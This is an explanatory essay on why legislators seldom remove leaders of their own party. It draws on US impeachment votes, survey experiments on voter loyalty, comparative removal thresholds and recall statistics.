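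Levinson and Pildes start from the premise that politicians mostly want to win elections and enact policies their supporters like. Neither goal depends much on how powerful Congress is compared with the presidency. A senator from the president's party usually gains when the president succeeds, so the senator has little reason to defend the Senate against the White House. When different parties hold Congress and the presidency, their rivalry makes the branches compete much as Madison predicted. When one party holds both, the rivalry is mainly between the majority in Congress and a minority that can't issue subpoenas or set the agenda. Levinson and Pildes proposed, among other remedies, giving the minority party its own powers of investigation, as Germany does.

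On this account, the United States has a usable impeachment power only some of the time. The history mostly agrees. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that the Watergate investigation, the 1975 inquiry into domestic spying, the Iran-Contra hearings and the impeachments of Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton all took place when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Democrats also controlled the House for both of Donald Trump's impeachments, which makes four out of four. (Johnson is an awkward case, because he was a Democrat whom Republicans had put on Abraham Lincoln's ticket.)

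Parties sometimes resist their own presidents, so New America goes too far in concluding that the separation of powers has long had no practical effect under one-party control. In 1966 J. William Fulbright, a Democratic senator, held televised hearings on the Vietnam War that embarrassed a Democratic president. Elinson, a legal scholar, argues more generally that factions within a party often obstruct its own president, while a fragmented opposition majority may struggle to restrain a president it dislikes. But factions mostly do this by blocking bills and holding hearings, and much more rarely go as far as removal.

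Others agree that parties protect their own leaders but don't accept that this is simply how the system works. *Separation of Powers?* (The Constitutionalist, 2021) treats legislators who defend the constitution only against the other party as evidence that the separation of powers has broken down.

### What a copartisan stands to lose

Legislators run under the same party label as their leader, often on the same day, so they can lose their seats if the leader is disgraced. That gives them a reason to remove the leader, but if they vote for removal, they publicly confirm the charges and then have to ask voters to trust the party again.

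Legislators also need their party's nomination. In some countries, party leaders decide who gets a winnable place on the ballot. American voters choose nominees in primaries, but a president who is popular with those voters can often decide the result by endorsing a candidate. A legislator in a safe seat therefore has more to fear from the president's supporters in the primary than from the other party in the general election.

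Most legislators in a leader's party campaigned for the leader, and voting to convict would lead people to ask why. The longer they have defended the leader, the more embarrassing it is to change their minds.

Finally, removing a leader can split the party. Suppose a party usually wins 52% of the vote to its opponent's 48%. If it removes its leader and one in ten of its voters stays home in protest, its share of the votes cast falls to 49.4% and it loses.

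Removing an American president does not usually hand power to the other party, because the vice president takes over. Convicting Clinton would have made Al Gore president, and convicting Trump in 2020 would have promoted Mike Pence. In both trials, senators from the president's party refused to convict even though their party would have kept the White House. They probably worried more about the personal and electoral risks of convicting than about their party losing the presidency.

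### Presidents and prime ministers

Parties find presidents particularly hard to discipline. Samuels and Shugart argue in *Presidents, Parties, and Prime Ministers* (2010) that this is because voters elect the president and the legislature separately, and a legislative majority cannot dismiss the president at will. In a parliamentary system, by contrast, the party that supplies the prime minister can also replace them.

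Separate elections also give presidents support that their parties lack. In Brazil's 2006 election, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won 49% of the presidential vote, while his Workers' Party won 15% of the legislative vote. Lula tended to do well where his party did badly. A party in that position depends on its president more than the reverse.

Margaret Thatcher had won three general elections in a row when Michael Heseltine challenged her for the Conservative leadership in 1990. She beat him by 204 votes to 152, but her lead was four votes short of what she needed to win outright, and she announced her resignation two days later. Her colleagues only had to find a leader they preferred, and nobody had to charge her with an offence or hold a vote in Parliament on her removal.

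Samuels and Shugart found just one case in the modern history of democracy in which a purely internal party conflict forced a president out early. That was one of more than 200 changes of president, whereas nearly a third of prime ministers left office because of politics within their party, according to Blumenau's (2012) review of their book for the LSE. Part of this roughly sixtyfold gap arises because presidents have fixed terms and often term limits, so most leave on schedule, while a prime minister can stay until somebody ends their tenure. The schedule also helps explain why parties rarely force presidents out, since colleagues who know when a president will leave can choose to wait.

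A leader's title makes little difference to how easily their party can remove them. In South Africa, where parliament elects the president, the ANC pushed out Thabo Mbeki in 2008 and later Jacob Zuma. Both cases were more like the Conservatives ousting Thatcher than like an impeachment. But presidents elected by voters, who are harder to remove, have become the norm. By 2005, 53 of the world's 81 democracies had one, although 29 of those also had a prime minister who answered to the legislature.

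Raúl Cubas Grau of Paraguay is the only president in a purely presidential system known to have faced impeachment by his own party's legislative majority. Cubas, a member of the Colorado Party, took office in August 1998 and quickly freed his ally Lino Oviedo, a former general serving a sentence for an attempted coup. He then defied a Supreme Court order to return Oviedo to prison. The Colorados were already divided between Oviedo's supporters and those of the vice president, Luis María Argaña. On 23 March 1999, gunmen murdered Argaña, and many Paraguayans blamed Oviedo and the president.

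The next day, Argaña's faction joined the opposition in the lower house to impeach Cubas. Snipers then killed protesters outside Congress, and Cubas resigned on 28 March, before the Senate reached a verdict. He is therefore not on the list of presidents removed by impeachment. The Colorados turned against him only after a murder, an open split and the defiance of a court, even though they did not have to give up the presidency, because the next in line was the president of the Senate, a member of Argaña's faction.

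### How copartisans voted in three Senate trials

The trials of Clinton and Trump give the clearest American evidence, because every senator had to take a side in public.

| Trial and charge | Votes to convict and acquit | President's party voting to convict | Other party voting to acquit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1999, perjury | 45–55 | 0 of 45 | 10 of 55 |
| Clinton, 1999, obstruction of justice | 50–50 | 0 of 45 | 5 of 55 |
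| Trump, 2020, abuse of power | 48–52 | 1 of 53 | 0 of 47 |
| Trump, 2020, obstruction of Congress | 47–53 | 0 of 53 | 0 of 47 |
| Trump, 2021, incitement of insurrection | 57–43 | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

(The Democratic totals for 2020 and 2021 include two independents who sat with the party.)

Over the three trials, senators from the president's own party had 148 opportunities to vote to convict on at least one charge, and they did so eight times. Mitt Romney did so twice, and in 2020 he became the first senator to vote to convict a president of his own party.

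The unanimous Democratic vote to acquit Clinton is weaker evidence of party protection than it seems. Clinton was popular at the time and the charges arose from an affair, so Democrats could vote to acquit without going against their voters or their consciences. Some Republicans also voted to acquit.

In 2021, seven Republican senators voted to convict Trump. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *January 6th* (2026) calls this the most bipartisan vote to convict an impeached president in American history, though it was still ten votes short. Trump had already left office, so a conviction could not have removed him, but it would have allowed the Senate to bar him from holding office again. Many Republicans said they voted to acquit because the Senate could not try a former president. Their leader, Mitch McConnell, took that position even though he held Trump responsible for the attack on the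 Capitol. He had earlier declined to bring the Senate back for a trial before Trump's term ended, which makes the legal argument look somewhat like an excuse.

No House Republican voted to impeach Trump in December 2019 (AP, *Led by Cheney, 10 House Republicans back Trump impeachment*). In January 2021, ten did, and the House impeached him by 232 to 197, according to Roll Call's *Meet the 10 Republicans who voted to impeach Trump* (2021). Those ten were about 5% of House Republicans, while the seven Republican senators who voted to convict were 14% of theirs. The difference fits the argument about nominations. Every House member who wanted to stay had to face the voters in 2022, but only one of the seven senators, Lisa Murkowski, ran that year. Two of the others had already announced their retirement.

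### The ten Republicans who voted to impeach

None of the ten will be in the House when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

| What happened | Representatives |
|---|---|
| Retired at the 2022 election | Anthony Gonzalez, John Katko, Adam Kinzinger, Fred Upton |
| Lost a 2022 primary to a challenger backed by Trump | Liz Cheney, Jaime Herrera Beutler, Peter Meijer, Tom Rice |
| Won in 2022 and 2024, did not run in 2026 | Dan Newhouse |
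| Won in 2022 and 2024, lost to a Democrat in 2026 | David Valadao |

Four of the six House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump after January 6 and ran again in 2022 lost their primaries as a result (NBC News, *Two Republicans who voted to impeach Trump after Jan. 6 return to the House*). In most election years, only a handful of the more than 400 House members lose a primary. It is less clear why the other four who voted to impeach retired, because new district maps had also made reelection harder for some of them.

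Cheney, the third-ranking House Republican, lost her leadership position as well. In February 2021 her colleagues voted by secret ballot to keep her, 145 to 61. Three months later, after she kept criticising Trump in public, they removed her by voice vote. The two votes are consistent with Kuran's distinction between private and public preferences, although some members had presumably changed their votes only because they were tired of the dispute.

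Both survivors had help. Washington Examiner's *Final tally* notes that Trump endorsed no one against Valadao in 2022, reportedly because Kevin McCarthy, the party's House leader, urged him to stay out of a district that Joe Biden had won by ten points. Newhouse ran in Washington state, where the top two candidates in an all-party primary advance to the general election. In 2024 he finished second in the primary to a Trump-endorsed Republican, then beat him in November, according to The Hill's *Last 2 pro-impeachment House Republicans survive reelection*. He would have lost an ordinary Republican primary. But Herrera Beutler lost under the same rules in 2022, so an all-party primary helps defectors without guaranteeing that they survive.

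Newhouse announced that he would not run in 2026 and said he had no reservations or remorse (*GOP Lawmaker Who Impeached Trump Is Fleeing Congress*, The Daily Beast, 2025). Valadao was then the last of the ten House Republicans who had voted to impeach Trump still seeking another term, and he lost (*House Republican David Valadao*, CBS News, 2026). His 2021 vote probably had little to do with his defeat. Miller's *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation* (2026) describes how five Republican incumbents in the state lost after its districts were redrawn.

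Punishing defectors also harmed the party. After Republican primary voters replaced Meijer and Herrera Beutler with Trump's candidates, Democrats won both seats. A party concerned only with its number of seats would have kept both incumbents. Primary voters evidently had other priorities, and they are the voters a potential defector has to worry about.

### How many voters punish their own side

A legislator could defy the leader more safely if enough of the party's voters cared about the misconduct. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) tested how many Americans put democratic principles ahead of party and policy.

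Graham and Svolik surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 voters in August and September 2018. Respondents first answered questions about party, policy and which political practices are democratic. One to three weeks later, each made 16 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature, 11 of them under the main design. Graham and Svolik randomly varied each candidate's age, gender, race, profession, experience, party and position on two policies.

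In seven of the 11 contests, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as wanting a governor from the same party to ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party, or to prosecute journalists who refused to reveal their sources. The opponent had a neutral item, such as service on a scheduling committee. In the other four contests, both candidates had neutral items. Because the positions were assigned at random, any systematic difference in support between the two sets of contests measures the penalty for undemocratic conduct.

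| Candidate | Support with a neutral position | Support with an undemocratic position | Share of supporters lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any candidate | 50.0% | 38.3% | 23% |
| Respondent's own party, against the other party | 63.1% | 54.8% | 13% |
| Other party, against the respondent's own | 37.0% | 24.4% | 34% |

Only about 13% of the people who would otherwise have supported their own party's candidate were willing to switch. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient towards their own side. In contests that combined party and policy as real elections usually do, the penalty fell to 3.5% of the vote. The vast majority of respondents had correctly rated these practices as undemocratic beforehand, so they understood what they were choosing.

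In Graham and Svolik's model, polarised candidates are harder to punish. Voters dislike both undemocratic conduct and policies far from their own views, and their dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from those views. Suppose two candidates stand at 4 and 6 on a ten-point policy scale, and undemocratic conduct adds 4 units of dislike. If the candidate at 6 behaves undemocratically, everyone between 5 and 6 switches to the rival. If the candidates instead stand at 2 and 8 and the one at 8 misbehaves, only voters between 5 and 5.33 switch, though everyone cares about democracy as much as before. Their survey showed the same pattern. Undemocratic candidates lost 12.9% of the vote among respondents who saw little policy difference between the two candidates, but 3.0% among those who saw the most.

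Removing a president whose running mate would take over is more like choosing between two candidates of the same party than choosing between parties, because voting against the offender does not help the other side. In same-party contests, undemocratic candidates lost 13.3% of the vote, only slightly more than the 10.4% they lost against the other party. The 13.3% figure overstates what they would lose in a real primary, because it includes supporters of the opposing party, who punished them most and in most states cannot vote in that primary.

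A real election gave a similar result. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special US House election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik compared how absentee and election-day votes in each precinct had shifted since the previous election. Voters punished the assault by voting across party lines only in politically moderate precincts, and Gianforte won by six points.

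Other studies also find that few partisans switch, but they differ on how worrying this is. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, reanalysed similar experiments and concluded that enough partisans in long-standing democracies switch to make democratic decline highly unlikely. In the Philippines, by contrast, 67% of the governing side's supporters remained loyal after learning of undemocratic conduct. Both readings can be right, because the effect of a small penalty depends on how close the election is. If 3.5% of voters move from one candidate to the other, the margin between them changes by seven points, which is enough to change the result of a close race but not that of a safe seat.

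Survey answers may also exaggerate what voters would do. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) compared experiments on political corruption and found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 points in surveys but nothing in field experiments, where researchers informed voters before real elections, though some of the field experiments probably failed to get voters' attention. Graham and Svolik's design reduces the exaggeration by making respondents give something up to punish a candidate, but their figures could still be too high.

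People can also disapprove of their party and still vote for it. *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments* (Aarslew, 2026) reports three experiments with 8,800 Americans. Few would vote against their party for subverting an election, but many felt less attached to it, mainly when the news came from a source on their own side. Critics in a leader's own party may therefore do the leader more harm than the opposition can, which would help explain why leaders punish them so hard.

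### Before polarisation, and outside the United States

Party loyalty cannot fully explain why removal is rare. From 1789 until late 1998, the House impeached one president and the Senate removed none. That period includes the mid-twentieth century, when both parties were loose coalitions and conservative southern Democrats often voted with Republicans. The House impeached presidents three times between 1998 and 2021, as the parties moved apart. Polarisation seems to have made impeachment easier but conviction harder, and the Senate has still never removed a president.

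Members of Congress were once more willing to support impeaching a president of their own party. In 1974, seven of the 17 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee voted for at least one article against Richard Nixon. In 2021, ten of 211 House Republicans voted to impeach Donald Trump. The comparison is imperfect because the first vote was in committee and the second in the full House, and because Nixon's own tapes had incriminated him.

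Parties also drop leaders who threaten their seats, if the rules make it easy. Australian parties replaced four sitting prime ministers between 2010 and 2018, and Britain's Conservatives forced out two in 2022 alone. Parties occasionally turn on presidents too. In 2024, members of South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's own party supplied the last votes needed to impeach him.

After Joe Biden's poor debate performance in June 2024, many Democrats pressed him to abandon his campaign for re-election, and within four weeks he did. Few asked him to give up the presidency, which he kept until the following January. His candidacy endangered their seats, while the remaining six months of his term did not. Whether a party protects its leader therefore seems to depend less on affection than on whether keeping the leader is the safer choice. Trump was more dangerous to oppose because he kept his influence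 over Republican primary voters even after losing an election.

### Protecting an electoral mandate

Members of a president's party may be right to resist removal. The president has won a national election for a fixed term, and a hostile majority in the legislature may want to reverse the result for ordinary political reasons. Alexander Hamilton warned in 1788 that impeachments might be decided by the strength of the parties rather than by guilt or innocence. If the president's allies refuse to convict without persuasive evidence, the accusers have to make a case that convinces people outside their own party.

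Peru's recent presidents had few reliable allies in Congress to protect them, and Congress removed several. Some may have deserved it, but a president whom Congress can remove whenever enough opponents agree does not really have a fixed term.

The argument that removal overrides the voters' choice is weaker when a running mate takes over, since the same voters elected both. It is weaker still when the charge concerns the election itself. Republicans could hardly defend Trump's mandate in 2021, when he had lost the election and was accused of inciting an attack on the vote count.

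Anyone who sincerely wants to protect electoral mandates should also protect those of the other party. Ten Republican senators did so in 1999 when they voted to acquit Clinton of perjury. No Democrat voted to acquit Trump in either trial, though Democrats would answer that he was accused of far worse. Graham and Svolik's respondents mostly failed a similar test of consistency, since they punished the other side's candidates much more than their own.

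## How voting rules set the number of defectors needed

Loyal copartisans can save a leader only if the rules give them enough votes to block the removal. In some systems a few defectors are enough to overcome that block, while in others a third of the party has to defect. The number comes from a simple subtraction:

defectors needed = votes required − votes already in favour

A defector is a member of the leader's party who votes for removal. The number of votes already in favour is usually the number of seats the leader's opponents hold.

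### Three cases

At Trump's second impeachment trial in February 2021, conviction required 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. The Democrats and their allies held 50 seats, so they needed 17 of the 50 Republicans but got only seven.

Conviction will require fewer defectors in the Senate that meets in January 2027. Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, puts the Democrats at 56 seats, including two independents who caucus with them. At least 11 of the 44 Republicans would have to join them to convict.

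Impeaching South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024 required 200 of the National Assembly's 300 votes. The opposition had 192, so it needed votes from only eight of the 108 members of Yoon's party.

All three cases required a two-thirds vote, but the share of the leader's party that had to defect ranged from 34% in the first case to 7% in the last. Peru's Congress also needs two-thirds, or 87 of its 130 members, to declare a president morally incapable. It removed Martín Vizcarra in 2020 with 105 votes, because he had no party of his own in Congress to protect him.

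### The odds of finding enough defectors

Small differences in the number needed can have a very large effect on the odds. Suppose that each copartisan has a 10% chance of defecting, whatever the others do. On average, 4.4 of the 44 Republican senators would then defect, far fewer than the 11 needed. In the South Korean case the average would be 10.8, comfortably more than eight. If the party has n members, d of them must defect and each does so with probability p, the chance of success is

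P(at least d defectors) = the sum, for k from d to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. This gives 0.3% for the 2027 Senate and 86% for South Korea, even though individual legislators are equally loyal in both.

But legislators don't decide independently. They follow the same news and polls, and a recording or a murder can shake all of them at once. Suppose that in one case out of five, a damaging revelation raises each copartisan's chance of defecting to 30%, and that in the other four cases the chance is 5%. The average is still 10%, but the odds of getting enough defectors are very different.

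| Case | Defectors needed | Share of the party | Chance if independent | Chance with a shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, 2021 | 17 of 50 | 34% | 0.0004% | 6% |
| US Senate, from 2027 | 11 of 44 | 25% | 0.3% | 16% |
| South Korea, 2024 | 8 of 108 | 7% | 86% | 34% |

The shock makes removal much more likely in the Senate, because 11 defectors are now plausible in the fifth of cases where the party turns against its leader. It makes removal less likely in South Korea, because in the other four-fifths the party is more loyal than before and eight defectors are hard to find. When removal requires many defectors, a leader's survival depends mostly on how often something turns the whole party at once, and much less on the party's usual loyalty.

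The 10%, 30% and 5% are invented, but real defections seem to bunch together. No senators voted to convict a president of their own party in Clinton's trial, one did in Trump's first trial, and seven did in his second. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies the Senate, expects something similar with ordinary bills. She says in Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more, since few senators are near the ideological centre.

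### When the accusers are divided

The formula can mislead if some of the leader's opponents don't want a removal. In 1805, the Senate tried Samuel Chase, a Supreme Court justice from the Federalist party. Conviction took 23 of 34 votes, and the rival Democratic-Republicans held 25 seats, so they could have convicted him without any Federalists even if two of their own members had voted to acquit. In the closest vote, six of them did, and the result was 19 to 15 for conviction, four votes short, as Kalt, a law professor, recounts in *Presidential Impeachment and Removal*. Chase had been openly partisan on the bench, but the six would not accept that as a ground for removing a judge.

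Some of today's Democrats might also break with their party. Stevenson notes that John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, has repeatedly crossed party lines on Trump's nominees and other major votes. Each Democrat who voted to acquit would raise the number of Republicans needed to convict by one.

### The prospects of a third Trump trial

From January, Democrats can impeach Trump without Republican votes. Stevenson cites an estimate of 259 House seats for them, 41 more than a majority.

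It is less clear whether Democrats want to impeach Trump. "We haven't ruled anything in, and we haven't ruled anything out," Hakeem Jeffries said in November (Political Wire, *Hakeem Jeffries Refuses to Rule Out Future Impeachments*, 2026). In private he has been telling colleagues about 2019, when testimony by Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen drew attention away from the Democrats' first big bill of the new Congress (Political Wire, *Democrats Say Impeaching Trump Isn’t Their First Priority*, 2026). Republicans expect an attempt anyway. In *Could Trump be impeached if Democrats win midterms?*, Bickerton (2026) quotes Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, predicting one on "day one", but thinks the Senate would probably acquit Trump again.

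If Republican senators defected at their 2021 rate of 14%, six of the 44 would vote to convict. The total would be 62, five votes short of conviction, so the defection rate would have to nearly double.

Crawford (2026), in *Trump Just Lost His Impeachment Shield*, argues that Republicans stayed loyal to Trump because he could end their careers in a primary, and that their midterm defeat has made this threat less credible. Bowers (2026), in *A Senate Conviction of Donald Trump Is No Longer Impossible*, still calls removal highly unlikely but no longer dismisses it, citing the size of the Democratic victory and a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia.

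Crawford's argument has a gap, because Republican primary voters are not the voters who gave Democrats their victory. A president can become unpopular nationally and still keep the support of primary voters. The first evidence since then also weighs against the argument. A week after the election, Thomas Massie was the only House Republican to oppose setting aside the articles of impeachment against Pete Hegseth, although this was the outgoing House and Hegseth was a cabinet secretary rather than a president.

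The election may also have changed which Republicans are left to persuade. Each Republican seat that Democrats win lowers the number of defectors needed by one, but this brings conviction no closer if the defeated senator would have voted to convict anyway. Dan Sullivan of Alaska, whom Peltola beat, had voted to acquit in 2021, so winning his seat does bring conviction closer. But a landslide tends to defeat senators from competitive states and leave those from safe states, who have the most to fear from a primary.

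Declaring Trump incapacitated would be even harder, because a disputed declaration would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans as well as the same 11 senators. Philip Wallach, a scholar of Congress, tells Stevenson that coalitions of this size are no longer inconceivable for overriding a veto, particularly on bills that return power to Congress. But a Republican can vote for such an override without ending a Republican presidency.

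### Absent members

Conviction requires two-thirds of the senators present, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If 16 Republicans missed the vote in 2027, the 56 Democrats would make up two-thirds of the remaining 84 and could convict on their own. Three absences have roughly the same effect as two defections. A Republican who wants Trump removed but fears a primary challenge could help by claiming to be ill, though voters would probably not believe the excuse if 16 senators used it at once.

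South Korea's rule is stricter. It requires two-thirds of all members, whether or not they attend, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. This also gives party leaders a way around the secret impeachment ballot, because they can see who enters the chamber even though they can't see how members vote. The first vote to impeach Yoon failed after most of his party walked out.

Paraguay's lower house impeaches by two-thirds of the members present, while its Senate removes by two-thirds of its full membership. The difference did not affect President Fernando Lugo's removal in 2012 because he had so few defenders.

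### Higher and lower thresholds

Two-thirds is the most common threshold. Among the constitutions in force in 2017, 54 required a two-thirds vote for a legislature to approve the removal of a head of state, while ten required three-quarters and seven a simple majority. To propose a removal, 53 required two-thirds and 20 a majority.

If a party with 56 of 100 seats wants to remove a Republican president, it needs no Republican defectors under a simple majority rule, four under a three-fifths rule, 11 under a two-thirds rule and 19 under a three-quarters rule. Those 19 would be 43% of the 44 Republicans.

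Some constitutions also penalise a failed attempt. In Tanzania, a removal motion needs signatures from a fifth of parliament, and if it fails, nobody can bring another for 20 months. In Austria, legislators can call a referendum on removing the president, but if voters side with the president, the National Council (the lower house) is dissolved. These rules discourage symbolic attempts, but they also make legislators more reluctant to try when they are unsure of winning.

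### What the accusers have to show

The legal grounds for removal affect how hard each defector is to win over, though not how many are needed. If a constitution allows removal only for a crime, a member of the leader's party can condemn the leader's conduct and still vote to acquit on the grounds that no crime has been proved. That justification isn't available if the constitution also allows removal for poor performance.

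Besides crimes and violations of the constitution, grounds for removal include incapacity, listed in a little over a third of constitutions with a removal procedure, and treason, listed in about as many. Some constitutions are much broader, such as Ghana's, which allows removal for conduct that brings the presidency into disrepute or harms the economy.

Hudson (2020), in *High Crimes and Misdemeanors*, found 49 national constitutions that copy at least one phrase from the US Constitution, but none that copies "high crimes and misdemeanors". Argentina's 1853 constitution came close, with "crimes and misdemeanors", but now allows impeachment for poor performance. Mexico instead narrowed its grounds for impeachment. Its 1857 constitution covered crimes, misdemeanours and omissions in office, while the text in force when Hudson wrote covered only treason and serious common crimes.

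At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, George Mason wanted to add "maladministration" to treason and bribery as grounds for impeachment. James Madison objected that such a vague term would let the Senate dismiss a president at will, so Mason proposed "high crimes and misdemeanors" instead. Kalt argues that even this phrase is broad, and that almost every president has done something that arguably fits it. In his view, the main limit on removal is the need to persuade a good part of the president's own party.

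That explanation fits the record better than a purely legal one. Officials' defenders have argued for a narrow definition of impeachable offenses since at least 1804, when the Senate tried John Pickering, a mentally ill Federalist judge who had presided over a case while drunk. The Federalists said that only indictable crimes counted, partly to protect other Federalist judges. The Democratic-Republicans had the votes and convicted him 19 to 7, entirely on party lines.

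Broad grounds don't necessarily make removal easy, because the procedure can still be demanding. In Dominica, a president can lose office for bringing it into "hatred, ridicule, or contempt", but only after two-thirds of the House vote for an inquiry, three judges investigate, and two-thirds of the House vote again. Worldwide, countries with broader grounds tend to have easier procedures, but the correlation is only 0.27.

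### Courts

In 61 constitutions, a court or constitutional council has a role in approving the removal, compared with 50 for a lower house. Courts have their own voting rules, and South Korea's Constitutional Court needs six votes to remove a president. When Yoon's case reached the court, three of its nine seats were vacant, so a single justice could have blocked his removal until two new ones joined. The eight justices who eventually decided the case voted unanimously to remove him.

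But a court can make the earlier steps easier. A legislator who votes to impeach can tell angry supporters that the judges will have the final say, which an American senator can't do. Judges may also be more believable on the facts. Kalt thinks establishing the facts has become the weakest part of the American process, because Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about what happened as well as whether it was wrong. To lead to removal, conduct has to be a removable offence in both parties' versions of events. A court's ruling is also harder to dismiss as partisan if it rejects weak charges. In 2017, South Korea's court accepted three of the seven charges against President Park Geun-hye and rejected the rest, including one over a ferry disaster that had killed hundreds of schoolchildren.

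Courts can also enforce rules of procedure without deciding the case. In 2015, Brazil's Supreme Court made the lower house replace a committee on Dilma Rousseff's impeachment because her opponents had packed it. American courts almost never do this. The chief justice presides over a president's trial, but the Supreme Court has otherwise treated impeachment as a matter for Congress.

### Who takes over

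Removing a president can hand the office to a deputy or lead to a new election, and copartisans and opponents have opposite preferences between the two. Suppose that holding the presidency is worth 10 units to a party, and that the president's party would have a 30% chance of winning a new election. By removing their president, copartisans lose nothing if a deputy from the same party takes over, but their party's expected value falls from 10 units to 3 if there is an election.

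The opposition, by contrast, expects to gain 7 units from an election and nothing from a deputy, who may even be a stronger opponent next time. A deputy from the president's own party therefore makes defectors easier to find but gives the opposition less reason to look for them. Since the opposition usually supports removal anyway, the deputy rule should make conviction easier overall. However, the trials of Clinton and Trump produced few defectors despite the deputy rule, which is a reason not to rely on this effect.

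The calculation changes if the deputy belongs to another party. Lugo's vice president, Federico Franco, belonged to the Liberals, the largest party in Lugo's coalition. The Liberals resigned from the cabinet just before the impeachment, voted for it and got the presidency. Rousseff's vice president, Michel Temer, was also from a different party, which abandoned her during the impeachment process. A president who chooses a deputy from an allied party in order to win an election gives that party a reason to leave the alliance later.

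An unappealing vice president can protect a president from removal. By 2020, the speaker of Brazil's lower house had about 48 petitions to impeach Jair Bolsonaro and had not let any advance, probably partly because many legislators did not trust the vice president, a former general named Hamilton Mourão, either.

A new election has the advantage of letting voters choose the replacement. In South Korea, the opposition won the elections that followed both removals. Brazil had no election for more than two years after Rousseff's suspension. Temer, who was more directly implicated in corruption than she had been, served out the term and was deeply unpopular. But the prospect of an election also makes it more tempting for an opposition that is ahead in the polls to start an impeachment just to force one.

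### The case for a high bar

A high threshold protects a president from being removed just because the other party controls the legislature. If the Senate convicted by simple majority, 56 Democrats could remove Trump in 2027 without persuading a single Republican, and a Republican Senate could do the same to the next Democratic president. The country is also more likely to accept the result when the accusers have to win over some of the president's supporters.

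High thresholds have drawbacks too. Members of the House can propose impeachment to please their supporters, knowing that the Senate will acquit and they won't have to answer for the consequences. If the lawful route is too hard, opponents may remove a leader another way, as Ecuador's Congress did when it declared President Abdalá Bucaram mentally incapacitated.

The two-thirds rule has rarely decided whether a president was removed. A majority of senators has voted to convict a president only twice, in the trials of Andrew Johnson in 1868 and Donald Trump in 2021, and both men were acquitted. Johnson survived by one vote, at 35 to 19, and Trump had already left office, so a simple-majority rule would have removed only Johnson if everyone had voted the same way. That is doubtful, because with a lower threshold the House would probably have impeached more often, and some senators who voted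 to convict knowing the president would be acquitted might have hesitated.

### What happened to democracy after removals

If removing presidents damaged democracy, that would be a strong reason to keep removal difficult. The Polity index gives some evidence on this. It rates countries from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), and those scoring 6 or more conventionally count as democracies. The table compares countries' scores two years before and after each of the ten removals between 1990 and 2017.

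| Country and year | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 1992 | 8 | 8 |
| Venezuela, 1993 | 9 | 8 |
| Madagascar, 1996 | 9 | 7 |
| Peru, 2000 | 1 | 9 |
| Philippines, 2001 | 8 | 8 |
| Indonesia, 2001 | 6 | 6 |
| Lithuania, 2004 | 10 | 10 |
| Paraguay, 2012 | 8 | 9 |
| Brazil, 2016 | 8 | 8 |
| South Korea, 2017 | 8 | 8 |

Six scores stayed the same, two rose and two fell, and every country was a democracy afterwards. Peru's large gain came from the collapse of Alberto Fujimori's authoritarian government, of which his removal was only one part. Failed attempts look similarly harmless. Of at least 20 impeachment votes that fell short, only one preceded a significant decline, in the Central African Republic in 2002.

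Ten cases are too few to rule out a serious risk. Nine of these countries were democracies beforehand, and even if one removal in five destroyed a democracy, there would be a 13% chance that all nine would survive. The list also leaves out presidents who fled or resigned before the process finished, and some of those cases turned out worse. Ukraine's score fell from 6 to 4 around Viktor Yanukovych's ousting in 2014, and Ecuador's fell from 6 to 5 around Lucio Gutiérrez's in 2005.

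The index is also crude. Paraguay's score rose even though Lugo had only two hours to present his defence and neighbouring governments called his removal an institutional coup. Two years may be too short to show lasting damage, and nobody knows how these countries would have scored if their presidents had stayed.

The scores are even weaker evidence of what would happen if a country lowered its threshold. Most of these presidents had already lost the support of the public and much of their own coalition, which is how their opponents met a high threshold. A lower threshold would let legislatures remove presidents who still had substantial support, and those removals could turn out quite differently. Presidents would also behave differently if they were easier to remove, so comparing countries with strict and lenient rules cannot isolate the effect of the rules.

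## Why most recall campaigns fail

Most recall campaigns fail, usually before anyone gets to vote, even though voters are in some ways better placed than legislators to remove an official. Voters don't need a party's nomination, nobody can expel them, and in most places a simple majority of those who turn out is enough.

| How recall efforts ended in 2025 | Officials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the ballot | 214 | 72% |
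| Official resigned | 22 | 7% |
| Voters kept the official | 15 | 5% |
| Voters removed the official | 46 | 15% |

The table covers the efforts in Ballotpedia's count that had concluded by the end of the year. Only 61 officials, about a fifth, faced a recall vote, and 46 of them (75%) lost.

Longer records show the same pattern, with somewhat lower success at the ballot. Joshua Spivak, who wrote *Recall Elections* (2021), estimated that about 60% of the recalls that reach the ballot succeed. Californians have launched roughly 180 recall attempts against state officials since 1913. Eleven qualified for the ballot and six removed the official, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 5* (2026).

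The success rate of recall petitions is easily confused with that of recalls that reach a ballot. The University of Houston's Election Lab counted 211 city recall elections from 2007 to 2022 and reports that 60% of incumbents, 57 in all, lost office. But 57 is 27% of 211, so the 60% presumably refers to about 95 officials who faced a vote.

### Starting a petition

Organisers first need a reason for a recall, though in many places any reason will do. Of the cities the UH Election Lab studied, 89% allowed recall and 64% set no specific criteria. But most protected new officials from recall for their first three or six months.

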